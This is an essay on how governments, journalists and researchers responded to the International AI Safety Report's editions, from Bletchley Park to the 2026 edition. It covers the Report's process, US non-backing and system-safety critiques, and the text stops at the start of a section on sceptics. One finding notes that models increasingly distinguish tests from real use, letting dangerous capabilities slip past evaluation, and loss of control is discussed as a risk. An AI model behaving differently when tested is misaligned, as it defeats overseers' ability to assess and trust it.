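# How Governments, the Press and Researchers Received the International AI Safety Report

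## What the Report is and what it means for a government to back it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the published evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose systems can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and generating images. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report, and the UK government hosts its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter Key Updates in between.

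Press coverage often describes the Report as backed by more than 30 countries. This backing means only that each government has nominated an adviser to the Report and is named in it. The governments have not approved the text or promised to act on it.

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, the UK government published *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that commissioned the Report. The countries present agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models. The statement names 29 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. They agreed only to a summary of existing research, with no new studies or policy recommendations, under a Chair whom the UK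 had chosen. The statement does not bind them to accept the Chair's conclusions.

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months later, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to it. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that the short time had left many important issues untouched or only briefly covered, and that he had kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest.

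The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 expert contributors, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page rounds up to 100. It appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released early test results in which its o3 model beat all earlier models on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished.

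When the first Key Update appeared, Bengio and the lead writers of the 2026 edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep pace with the field. The Australian Department of Industry dates the first update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk, to 15 October 2025 (*First key update*, 2025) and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, to 25 November (*Second key update*, 2025).

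The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a think-tank briefing, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

No later edition or Key Update appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* page, last updated in June, still describes the February edition as the second major instalment. On 1 July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, released a preliminary report (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It is easy to mistake for a third instalment, but the panel is a separate body.

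### What it covers

Each full edition of the Report is organized around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist for reducing those risks. The Report mentions benefits but does not weigh them against the harms.

The list of risks has changed between editions, so people who commented on different editions were not responding to the same scope. The 2025 edition had whole sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For 2026, Bengio and the other contributors dropped the last four and narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explained in the foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement broader efforts such as the UN panel's.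 The 2026 edition kept labour markets and added a section on risks to human autonomy.

The Report has been barred from making policy recommendations since it was commissioned, but its writers can still describe a safeguard, assess the evidence that it works and note that a regulator could require it. They also describe what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave the public exposed.

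As for findings, a handful come up again and again in the later reactions. In the interim report the experts agreed that capabilities were growing quickly by many measures, and disagreed about how fast they would grow next and how likely the worst outcomes were. By February 2026 the writers had more to point to:

- AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and coding agents could reliably do some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.
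- Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.
- Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so that a dangerous capability could slip through testing unnoticed.
- Twelve companies had published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remained voluntary.

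The coding figure is from when the edition was written and quickly became outdated. The point about testing depends less on any one model and is directly relevant to how far governments can rely on what developers report.

### How an edition is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) briefly sets out the Report's basic principles and procedures. It formally covers the interim report and the first full edition, and the 2026 edition follows the same outline.

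Governments are involved from the start, because each participating country and international organisation nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel. The nominee need not be an official. For the 2025 edition, Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Kenya a ministry official, Japan a Sony executive and Chile a university academic. The Chair separately chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, though the secretariat can suggest names for the writing team.

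The 2026 writing team had more than 30 members, and outside specialists read their early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. Under the 2024 rules, the panel should meet at least twice for each report. Bengio excluded the private sector for one publication, but he and his colleagues thank 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, for reviewing the 2026 edition.

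The writers and Chair then take up the reviewers' comments they find appropriate. Reviewers have no vote. The 2026 edition describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only". If panel members disagree with each other or with the draft, the Chair must look for consensus under the UK government rules and, failing that, decide. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

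One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, objected in the interim report that its tone was excessively negative and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio printed both objections near the end of the report, on a page headed "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a page in its contents, which could mean that the panel was satisfied or that nobody asked to record an objection.

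Governments and companies can influence the Report's text. Officials sit on the panel and companies review drafts, and both are asked for comments in the expectation that some of the comments will change it. The secretariat, which is based in the UK's AI Security Institute, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. The UK government therefore overstated the Report's independence when it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. The procedure supports the narrower claim that no government or company can force a change or block publication, which is probably what matters for judging the Report's findings.

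### What "backed by over 30 countries" means

The phrase comes from the make-up of the panel, which has shifted a little from one publication to the next.

| Publication | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| 2025 edition | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
| 2026 edition | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | 32 |

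The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly wealthy states. The United States is missing in 2026 because it declined to back that edition. Its Department of Commerce still had a nominee on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list when the list was updated in July 2025, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still listed 30 countries that November.

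For the 2026 edition, "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct, but "over 30 countries" is not. Bengio and colleagues give the exact figure in the abstract, 29 nations and three organisations. Elsewhere in the edition they use the longer phrase, which a hurried reader can easily take to mean more than 30 countries plus some organisations. The press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, has the same ambiguity. It also describes the Report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel", so in this wording the backing comes from the panel, not the governments.

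Secondary accounts describe the Report's international makeup even more loosely. BISI gives the panel nominees from more than 30 countries "alongside" the three organisations, which overstates the number of countries by at least two. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a story on the German technology site heise, describes the 100 experts themselves as coming from more than 30 countries. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* gives the impression that governments and international organisations nominated all 100, but they nominated about a third. The Chair's team chose the writers, most of whom work at British or American institutions, so the Report's international breadth lies mainly in the people who comment on it.

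A government takes on very little when it nominates someone to the panel. According to the UK government, panel members advise the Chair and will "share and promote" the findings in their own countries. This is the closest thing to an obligation, and it falls on the nominee. A government did not strictly need to have filled its seat, since a July 2025 notice described a panel from 30 nations while listing the places for Australia and the Philippines as awaiting nominations.

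Each edition also carries a disclaimer. According to the 2024 and 2025 versions, the Report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues softened this to "does not necessarily represent" and added that neither the Report nor its panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. A minister can therefore back the Report, and even write a warm foreword to it, while rejecting every regulation that others might base on it.

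Backing the Report shows that a government thought the process merited a nominee and was willing to be listed. Even this was not trivial, given that the list included China in every edition and the United States until 2026. But backing is evidence of a government's attitude to the process, and only weak evidence of its view of the findings.

### The comparison with climate science

People often compare the Report with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. When the UK government announced the Report's guiding principles in February 2024, it described them as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Both projects summarise existing research for governments, but they differ in who has the final say.

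Governments approve the part of an IPCC report that most people read. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), a record of one IPCC session, describes the process. Experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments review a third. Delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The long scientific report it summarizes does not go through line-by-line approval. The International AI Safety Report has no equivalent approval stage for any of its text, including its executive summary.

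Line-by-line approval takes time. The March 2023 session, where delegates approved the summary that closed the IPCC's sixth round of assessments, ended 49 hours late, and IISD noted concerns about a "lack of inclusivity" as a result. Two extra days are not much in a cycle that lasts years, so line-by-line approval cannot by itself explain why the IPCC is slow. The earlier rounds of government review also take time. But a note like Bengio's on o3, which he added in the last weeks before publication, would be unlikely to get through either stage. Governments would also probably find it harder to agree on AI than on climate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that AI's effects are more difficult to measure and predict, and more entangled in rivalry between states.

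In return, the IPCC gets political weight. Its factsheet explains that government endorsement underpins the authority of its reports (IPCC, 2024). *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes how approving the summaries makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the content. A government that has agreed to a sentence in an IPCC summary will find it awkward to dispute that sentence later, whereas a government that backs the International AI Safety Report can dispute any sentence in it and cite the disclaimer in support.

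The same arrangement protects the writers. The interim report printed Seoighe's complaint about tone at the back. At the IPCC, a government delegation with the same complaint could have held up the summary until the wording changed. The 2026 edition also didn't need American agreement to be published.

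## How governments and the press responded to each edition

Governments have commented on the Report mostly in the press releases that launch each edition, where ministers praise it in general terms. The joint texts from the AI summits are better evidence of what governments thought of it, because many countries had to agree on the wording and were not required to mention the Report.

### The interim report and the Seoul summit

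The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. In its launch release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, then technology secretary Michelle Donelan predicted that Bengio's work would play "a substantial role" in the summit discussions. Her statement is mostly about international cooperation and the legacy of Bletchley Park, and it mentions none of the report's findings.

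Elsewhere in the release, officials described the findings fairly. They gave a paragraph to disagreements among experts, including over the likelihood of mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. They described the document itself less carefully, calling it "new research supported by over 30 nations", when it summarised existing research and had the support of exactly 30 nations.

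The release also includes praise from 13 academics and national advisers, several of whom had worked on the report. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, was glad that the report had incorporated Zeng's main suggestions. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, called the report "brave and insightful" and hoped that future ones would include the voices of First Nations peoples. John McDermid, who directs a centre for the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, thought it would be particularly relevant to people who want to apply the precautionary principle. The UK government had a wider audience in mind, policymakers "across the globe". The 13 do not include Seoighe, whose objections Bengio had printed at the back of the report.

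The Seoul summit produced three texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints in full. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a Declaration that does not name the interim report, though its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), does. In the annex, the leaders, including the American president, said they intended to use assessments such as the Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement in which they "note the publication" of the interim report, resolve to work together on future reports of this kind, and look forward to the final version.

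The annex is probably the closest that a group of governments has come to promising to use the Report, although the leaders left themselves plenty of discretion with "where appropriate" and "such as". The ministers chose a less enthusiastic verb, "note", which in a diplomatic text means acknowledging that something exists. The leaders, by contrast, chose to "welcome" the OECD's updated AI principles in their Declaration. China signed none of the three texts, although it had a nominee on the panel.

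### The launch of the 2025 edition

Eight months later, the UK government predicted that the first full edition would "become the global handbook on AI safety". The phrase appears twice at the top of its launch release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. A handbook usually tells people what to do, which the Report's writers are not allowed to do. The release also wrongly says that 30 countries put forward all 100 experts, a mistake CADE also made a year later.

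Peter Kyle, who had replaced Donelan after a change of government, began with economic growth, public services and living standards, then added that "safety must be baked in from the outset". Kyle considered the Report useful because it would help decision-makers "seize the opportunities of AI". Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, said more about the science. Chappaz called safety a foundation for trust and adoption, wanted the work to continue for the long term "in the general interest", and expected it to inform "crucial discussions" at the Paris summit. As the summit's host, the French government could help bring that about. The release lists the United States and China among the Report's supporters but quotes no official from either.

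News stories at the launch stayed fairly close to the report's text. The Associated Press story, which ran in the *Idaho Business Review* as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, kept the uncertainty in its headline with the word "could". Its reporter treated joint US and Chinese backing as a rare case of cooperation, in the same week that the Chinese company DeepSeek had stunned the industry with a cheap chatbot. In the insurance trade press, Carrier Management (2025) started with familiar harms, such as deepfakes, scams and biased results, before turning to newer risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging". Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* opened with the high degree of uncertainty about many threats and how to deal with them.

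*'The stakes are high'* (2025), in the Irish outlet Silicon Republic, gave the most informative account of how the text had changed. Seoighe said in it that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts because they neglected human rights, and that the UK team addressed this in later versions. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. The changes and her role help explain, at least for Ireland, why the 2025 edition has no page of differing views. Seoighe also said the experts still disagreed, mainly about timing. Some thought people could lose control of AI fairly soon, and others thought this was decades away.

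A week later the coverage changed, because reporters were now writing up what Bengio told them in person. On Sky News, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) was a reasonable story about a disagreement between famous scientists, but it mentioned the Report only once, to explain who Bengio was, and gave none of its findings. Clarke also sought views other than Bengio's. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no machine was nearly as smart as a house cat in its understanding of the physical world. Lord Vallance, the UK science minister, doubted that any single company or country would come to dominate AI.

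Agence France-Presse covered Bengio's presentation of the Report in Paris on 6 February. Free Malaysia Today (2025), the Kenyan newspaper The Standard (2025) and The Sun (Malaysia) all ran its story under the headline *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. In the story, Bengio first discussed fake content, biological attacks and cyberattacks, then raised loss of control as a longer-term fear. The headline led with the most speculative risk and left out how uncertain it was. In a photo caption, Free Malaysia Today also described the Report as pushing for tighter regulation, which the Report's writers had no mandate to do. Because all three outlets used the same copy, they are poor evidence of how journalists outside Europe and North America judged the Report for themselves.

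### What happened to the Report in Paris

Bengio gave that presentation at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, during the scientific events before the leaders' meeting. The Report seems to have had very little presence at the main summit. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published two critical accounts of the summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the organisers relegated discussion of the Report to "a back room", while participants hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and accuses France of sidelining the Report's 100 scientists.

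Others were just as unhappy. Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks that leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). The AI company Anthropic also called the summit a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called it "a real belly-flop" (TIME, *AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit*). The forecaster and commentator Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss a report it had supported.

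All of these people wanted a summit about safety, so some disappointment was to be expected. But AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, from a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, agrees with them on the main point despite its different slant. It calls the Report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". It also notes that the Report is long, and that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK responded to it with "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Not everyone thought that safety had vanished from Paris. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, told Axios that the right conversations were taking place among the people there, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress.

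The summit's joint statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, bases its actions on "science, solutions" and "policy standards". The signatories did not name the Report where they set out these principles, although it was the obvious example of the science. According to Business Standard, 58 countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and the UK did not sign the statement, which was the summit's main text, although the UK had commissioned the Report to inform such summits.

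A change of agenda probably explains much of this. In Seoul, ministers had planned to develop proposals by the Paris summit for defining when an AI system's risks would become severe without safeguards. Negotiators working on those proposals would have had an immediate use for a review of the evidence. France instead focused the summit mainly on investment and economic opportunity, and President Macron announced €109 billion in private funding. The US vice president, JD Vance, opened his speech by saying he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* cited that line as capturing the tone.

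Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who contributed to the Report, had some sympathy with Vance. Kapoor thought Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. In Kapoor's view, speculation about existential risk had crowded out safety work based on evidence. But Kapoor warned in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that disavowing safety outright would encourage companies to take more risks, and argued that countries should consider the Report's evidence as they embrace AI. Chappaz's forecast came true in that people discussed the Report in Paris, but there is little sign that it affected what governments agreed there.

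### The 2026 edition in London, New Delhi and the news

PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the October launch notice, quotes only Bengio. Ministers commented again on the second full edition, when the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report released statements from the UK and from India, which was about to host the next summit.

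Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote that trust was crucial to unlocking AI's potential, including better public services, jobs and innovation, and promised to keep people safe. He praised the Report as a "strong scientific evidence-base" for decisions but mentioned none of its evidence. Both his statement and Kyle's from the year before would have fitted either the 2025 or the 2026 edition.

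A statement by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, seems to have drawn on the Report's contents. Vaishnaw singled out tests of what models can do, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. Vaishnaw also pointed to weaknesses that the Report had stressed, such as immature risk management and a shortage of quantitative benchmarks. The rest of the statement covers openness of AI models, fair access to computing power and data, and the needs of the Global South, and reads more like India's agenda for its own summit than a response to the Report.

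India's statement, from Vaishnaw, probably arrived late. The Office of the Chair reissued the release on 5 February, two days after the launch, with "an additional quote at the end", and Vaishnaw's is the last quote in it.

The Report got a more visible place in New Delhi than it had in Paris. Bengio, who had told Transformer not to expect treaties (*Yoshua Bengio*), took part in a discussion of the 2026 edition at the summit. Safety experts there warned that governments might be unprepared for machines that increasingly act on their own, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. The session shows that the organisers were willing to have the Report discussed, but not that the officials who negotiated the summit's outcomes used it.

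Chinese and EU officials have said much less. None appears in the launch releases, except arguably Zeng, who spoke in 2024 as an academic and panel member. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline at a UN meeting on AI governance in summer 2026. But that meeting was considering the UN panel's scientific report, not this one. The state-owned China Daily covered the 2026 edition favourably, with Bengio sounding hopeful and Clare urging policymakers to understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in". It correctly noted that the Report makes no policy recommendations. The coverage suggests that Beijing was comfortable with the Report, but it is not a government statement.

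Western outlets led with rather different findings in 2026. The German site heise reported in its headline that existing safety practices were insufficient, but left out the other half of the finding, that many safeguards were improving. In Canada, BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* covered fraud, cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, which already had victims. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) again opened with uncertainty, and quoted the report's description of the path of general-purpose AI as "deeply uncertain". It also listed the environment among the topics covered, although Bengio and colleagues had dropped the environmental section. None of these stories led with loss of control, which had made headlines from Kuala Lumpur to Nairobi a year earlier.

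### The United States drops off the list

Some journalists covering the Report in 2026 focused on the absence of US backing. A year earlier, the Associated Press had found it remarkable to see the United States listed beside China. In 2026 China was still listed, but the US was not. Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back the final version and said that American officials had given feedback on earlier ones. The Department of Commerce, which had held the American place on the panel, did not respond to a request for comment. The US government appears to have given no public explanation by early December 2026.

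The only account of the US refusal to back the Report comes from the Report's chair, and the word "sign" is imprecise, since backing involves no signature. A newsletter item in TIME's *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma* overstated the episode by describing a US "snub" of an "intergovernmental" report that 30 governments and organisations had "cosigned". The refusal had little practical effect, since the edition came out anyway. It is still hard to explain, because staying on the list would have had almost no drawbacks for the US.

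American officials may have disliked the content. They had commented on drafts, and the edition contains plenty that an administration focused on AI opportunity might not want to be associated with. Seoighe had asked for a printed objection in 2024, but the Americans apparently did not. Either they had no specific objection they wanted on the record, or they preferred to leave altogether.

The refusal could also have had little to do with AI. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and an international scientific report with UN involvement would have been easy to drop in the same month. The timing fits, since the American name probably came off the list between the November Key Update and February. But the administration had not given up on international AI meetings entirely. According to Brookings, White House adviser Katie Strickland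 spoke in favour of adoption and economic growth at the UN meeting in the summer.

A third possibility is that the US government no longer wanted to be associated with the word "safety". Vance had said as much in Paris, and Lawfare describes a wider shift in the G7, the group of large advanced economies, from concern about AI safety towards talk of prosperity. This explanation seems incomplete, because Vance spoke a year before the 2026 edition and the US apparently stayed on the list through both Key Updates. The other six G7 countries also changed their tone in the same way, yet Bengio and colleagues still named them all as backers.

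These explanations are compatible, and it is also possible that nobody with the authority to approve the listing got round to it. The American comments on the drafts would help to choose between them. Hostile comments would point to the content as the reason, while routine technical corrections would suggest that the decision came from somewhere else in the government. Bengio has said that the US gave feedback, but not what it contained. He responded mildly to the loss, saying only that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

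## How researchers and companies judged the Report

Researchers have judged the Report in more detail than ministers or journalists did. Most think it summarizes the evidence well, but some doubt that a summary is enough, and others think its writers misunderstand what "safety" means. Few of these researchers are complete outsiders. Several had written for an edition or later helped with one, which makes their praise slightly weaker evidence of the Report's quality. Their involvement also made it easier for some of their criticism to influence the text.

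### Whether a summary is enough

The first careful assessment, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, appeared in August 2024, three months after the interim report. It drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative had held that July. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and were impressed that its writers had acknowledged so much uncertainty and debate despite having so little time and money.

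They also found many shortcomings. The interim report covered only general-purpose AI, so it left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already having large effects. It dealt with risks, while many governments care at least as much about benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, under rules the UK alone had set. The writers relied on published sources and had no way to include companies' internal data, classified material or public comments.

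The later editions still covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, drew only on published research and involved about 30 countries. The main change was that companies, which Bengio had kept out of the interim report, began to review drafts. The writers can therefore hear from people who have seen internal company data, though they still don't have access to the data itself.

Pouget and colleagues would probably not have been surprised by the weaknesses, which they regarded as unavoidable compromises because fixing one tends to make another worse. Including more countries slows the work. A broader scope gives governments more to argue about, and requiring all sources to be peer-reviewed would exclude much of the newest research. Independent scientists can work quickly, but governments feel less bound by a text they did not help produce.

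The paper proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and member states would help to write it, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce the other, on advanced AI only, every year, with more countries involved and a permanent international host. The paper suggested three possible hosts, but the network of government AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had weaker funding. It recommended that the UK process continue until something replaced it.

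About half of this has happened. Bengio gave the UN's work as one reason for narrowing the 2026 edition, the sort of coordination Pouget and colleagues wanted. But the secretariat is still in a UK government institute, and the UN chose a panel of 40 experts, which looks closer to the scientist-led design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. Two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, are among the writers of the 2026 edition.

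In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani (2025), a Stanford researcher who wrote for both full editions of the Report, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considers the Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but argues that a synthesis can only record existing agreement and that nobody is working to form a consensus. He says this would require experts to meet repeatedly and argue until they either agree or can state exactly where they differ.

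The ministers Kyle and Chappaz had blurred this distinction in their foreword to the 2025 edition, where they promised to keep up the effort "to drive global scientific consensus". Bommasani himself overstated the backing of 30 nations for the Report when he called it an "endorsement".

Bommasani did not want the Report to take on the extra work of running a consensus process, since the synthesis alone takes more than a hundred people many months. The proposal is for NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to run the process and for the Report to publish the results. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, and researchers trust it more than the AI summits, where politics interferes. The process could borrow the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for likelihoods and its practice of publishing dissent.

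The difficulty is that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and many of its attendees work in it. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. This seems optimistic, because Bengio has let companies comment on drafts but not decide anything, whereas at NeurIPS their employees would be among those whose agreement counts. In the meantime, Bengio and colleagues have tried to describe uncertainty more precisely, using new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present specific scenarios and forecasts for the 2026 Report. This gives policymakers a clearer range of possible futures, though not an agreed view of which is likely.

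### The system safety critique

A week after the 2025 launch, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made a more basic objection, arguing in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) that the Report's writers had the wrong idea of safety. Dobbe works in system safety and relies mainly on the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. Leveson and others in the field have spent decades studying accidents in software-controlled systems, which they trace to how machines, people and organisations interact.

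Dobbe concludes from this that safety is a property of whole systems, never of a model alone. The 2025 glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". It defined a system as one or more models plus components such as filters and a user interface, leaving out the users and the organisation around them. Dobbe worries that someone who defines a system this way will look for fixes in the models and components, and may overlook staff training, work protocols or a ban on certain uses.

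This is a fair criticism of the definitions, but a less fair description of the whole edition. The 2025 writers listed a "system safety" approach among the key points of their overview of risk management, and said that it includes organisational structures and human factors. They also complained that most tests examine the model with little regard for who uses it and for what. Dobbe acknowledges the passage on system safety, but points out that the executive summary omits it. This matters because many officials will read only the summary. The passage also appeared in a chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management", which lends some support to the claim in Dobbe's title.

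The 2026 edition moved partly toward Dobbe's position, and it treats system safety more accurately but less prominently. Bengio and colleagues now define safety as being unlikely to cause harm, and they call the chapter "Risk management". They also define systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding accidents that arise from interactions between parts, even when no single part fails. But their definition of an AI system still leaves out its users. They also dropped system safety from the key points on risk management practices and now list it as one of 14 methods in a table.

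It is not clear whether any of this was a reply to Dobbe, and the writers do not seem to have published one. They could easily have heard the argument, though, because Dobbe and AJung Moon were informal reviewers of the 2026 edition and Shalaleh Rismani was one of its core writers. The three wrote a paper together in 2024 on analysing hazards in AI systems.

Dobbe also distinguishes reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what it is supposed to do, and engineers can measure that without knowing much about its surroundings. An accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but it is dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots train for sudden changes and get updated measurements.

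The distinction between safety and reliability is sound, but Dobbe's main example of the writers missing it is weak. In that example, they concede that no current method can "reliably prevent" overtly unsafe behaviour, but "reliably" is an ordinary adverb and the sentence means that safeguards often fail. A better example is the 2025 passage on lessons from other fields. It describes reliability engineering as the broader discipline, which also deals with non-critical failures, as if safety were just reliability in the cases that matter most. The 2026 glossary has separate entries for the two.

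The new definition would not meet the stricter standard in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, because "unlikely to cause harm" is a claim about probability. Under the paper's standard, a safety claim has to cover every foreseen state of a system and its environment, and the aim is to eliminate losses rather than keep them below a tolerable probability. This makes sense for a railway signal, where engineers can list most of the states in advance, but nobody could do that for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for anything they like.

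Dobbe also complains that the 2025 writers list their risks without saying how complete the list is or how they chose it. Bengio and colleagues give a better answer in the 2026 edition. They trace their focus on emerging risks to the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park, and say they settled on it after "extensive consultation", though they do not say in their introduction whom they consulted. "Emerging" is also a hard criterion to apply. The 2026 edition keeps effects on jobs and gives human autonomy its own section but drops bias, although the 2025 writers had counted biased outputs among the harms that AI was already causing.

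In another respect, the new focus takes the Report further from what Dobbe wanted. Dobbe begins with AI's energy use, deepening inequality and threats to democracy. Bengio and colleagues now leave broad concerns like these to bodies such as the UN panel, which is reasonable if those bodies address them.

A related complaint is about who is to blame for malfunctions. The 2025 Report discussed malfunctions that cause harm even though users intend none. Dobbe replies that once developers know how a product tends to fail, the harm is foreseeable and it is their job to prevent it. Dobbe argues that calling the harm unintended risks shifting responsibility to users who could not have spotted the fault. The 2026 Report treats responsibility as an open problem. It says that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle them.

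Dobbe's conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can say whether software is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.
2. Developers build general-purpose models for uses that they have not specified.
3. They therefore cannot state what safety would require, and can only add filters and further training to a finished model that they do not fully understand.

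In safety-critical settings, Dobbe would often prefer simpler models built for the purpose.

Dobbe's argument is a convincing warning against certifying a model as safe for every use, and the 2026 Report accepts its premise. The Report defines a safety case, the structured argument that a developer makes for its system, as applying to "a given operational context". Dobbe's argument works less well for misuse. A model that can help a novice build a biological weapon is dangerous almost anywhere the public can reach it. A government deciding how to respond to a new release therefore needs some judgement about the model itself, whether or not "safe" is the right word for it. Dobbe could answer that the best protection may lie elsewhere, for example in controls on laboratory materials. The 2026 Report also mentions such controls, so the two sides are closer on this point than Dobbe's title suggests.

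### Sceptics inside the process

Some well-known critics of AI risk claims worked on the Report. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI hype. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the interim report and both full editions, and Kapoor helped write the full editions.

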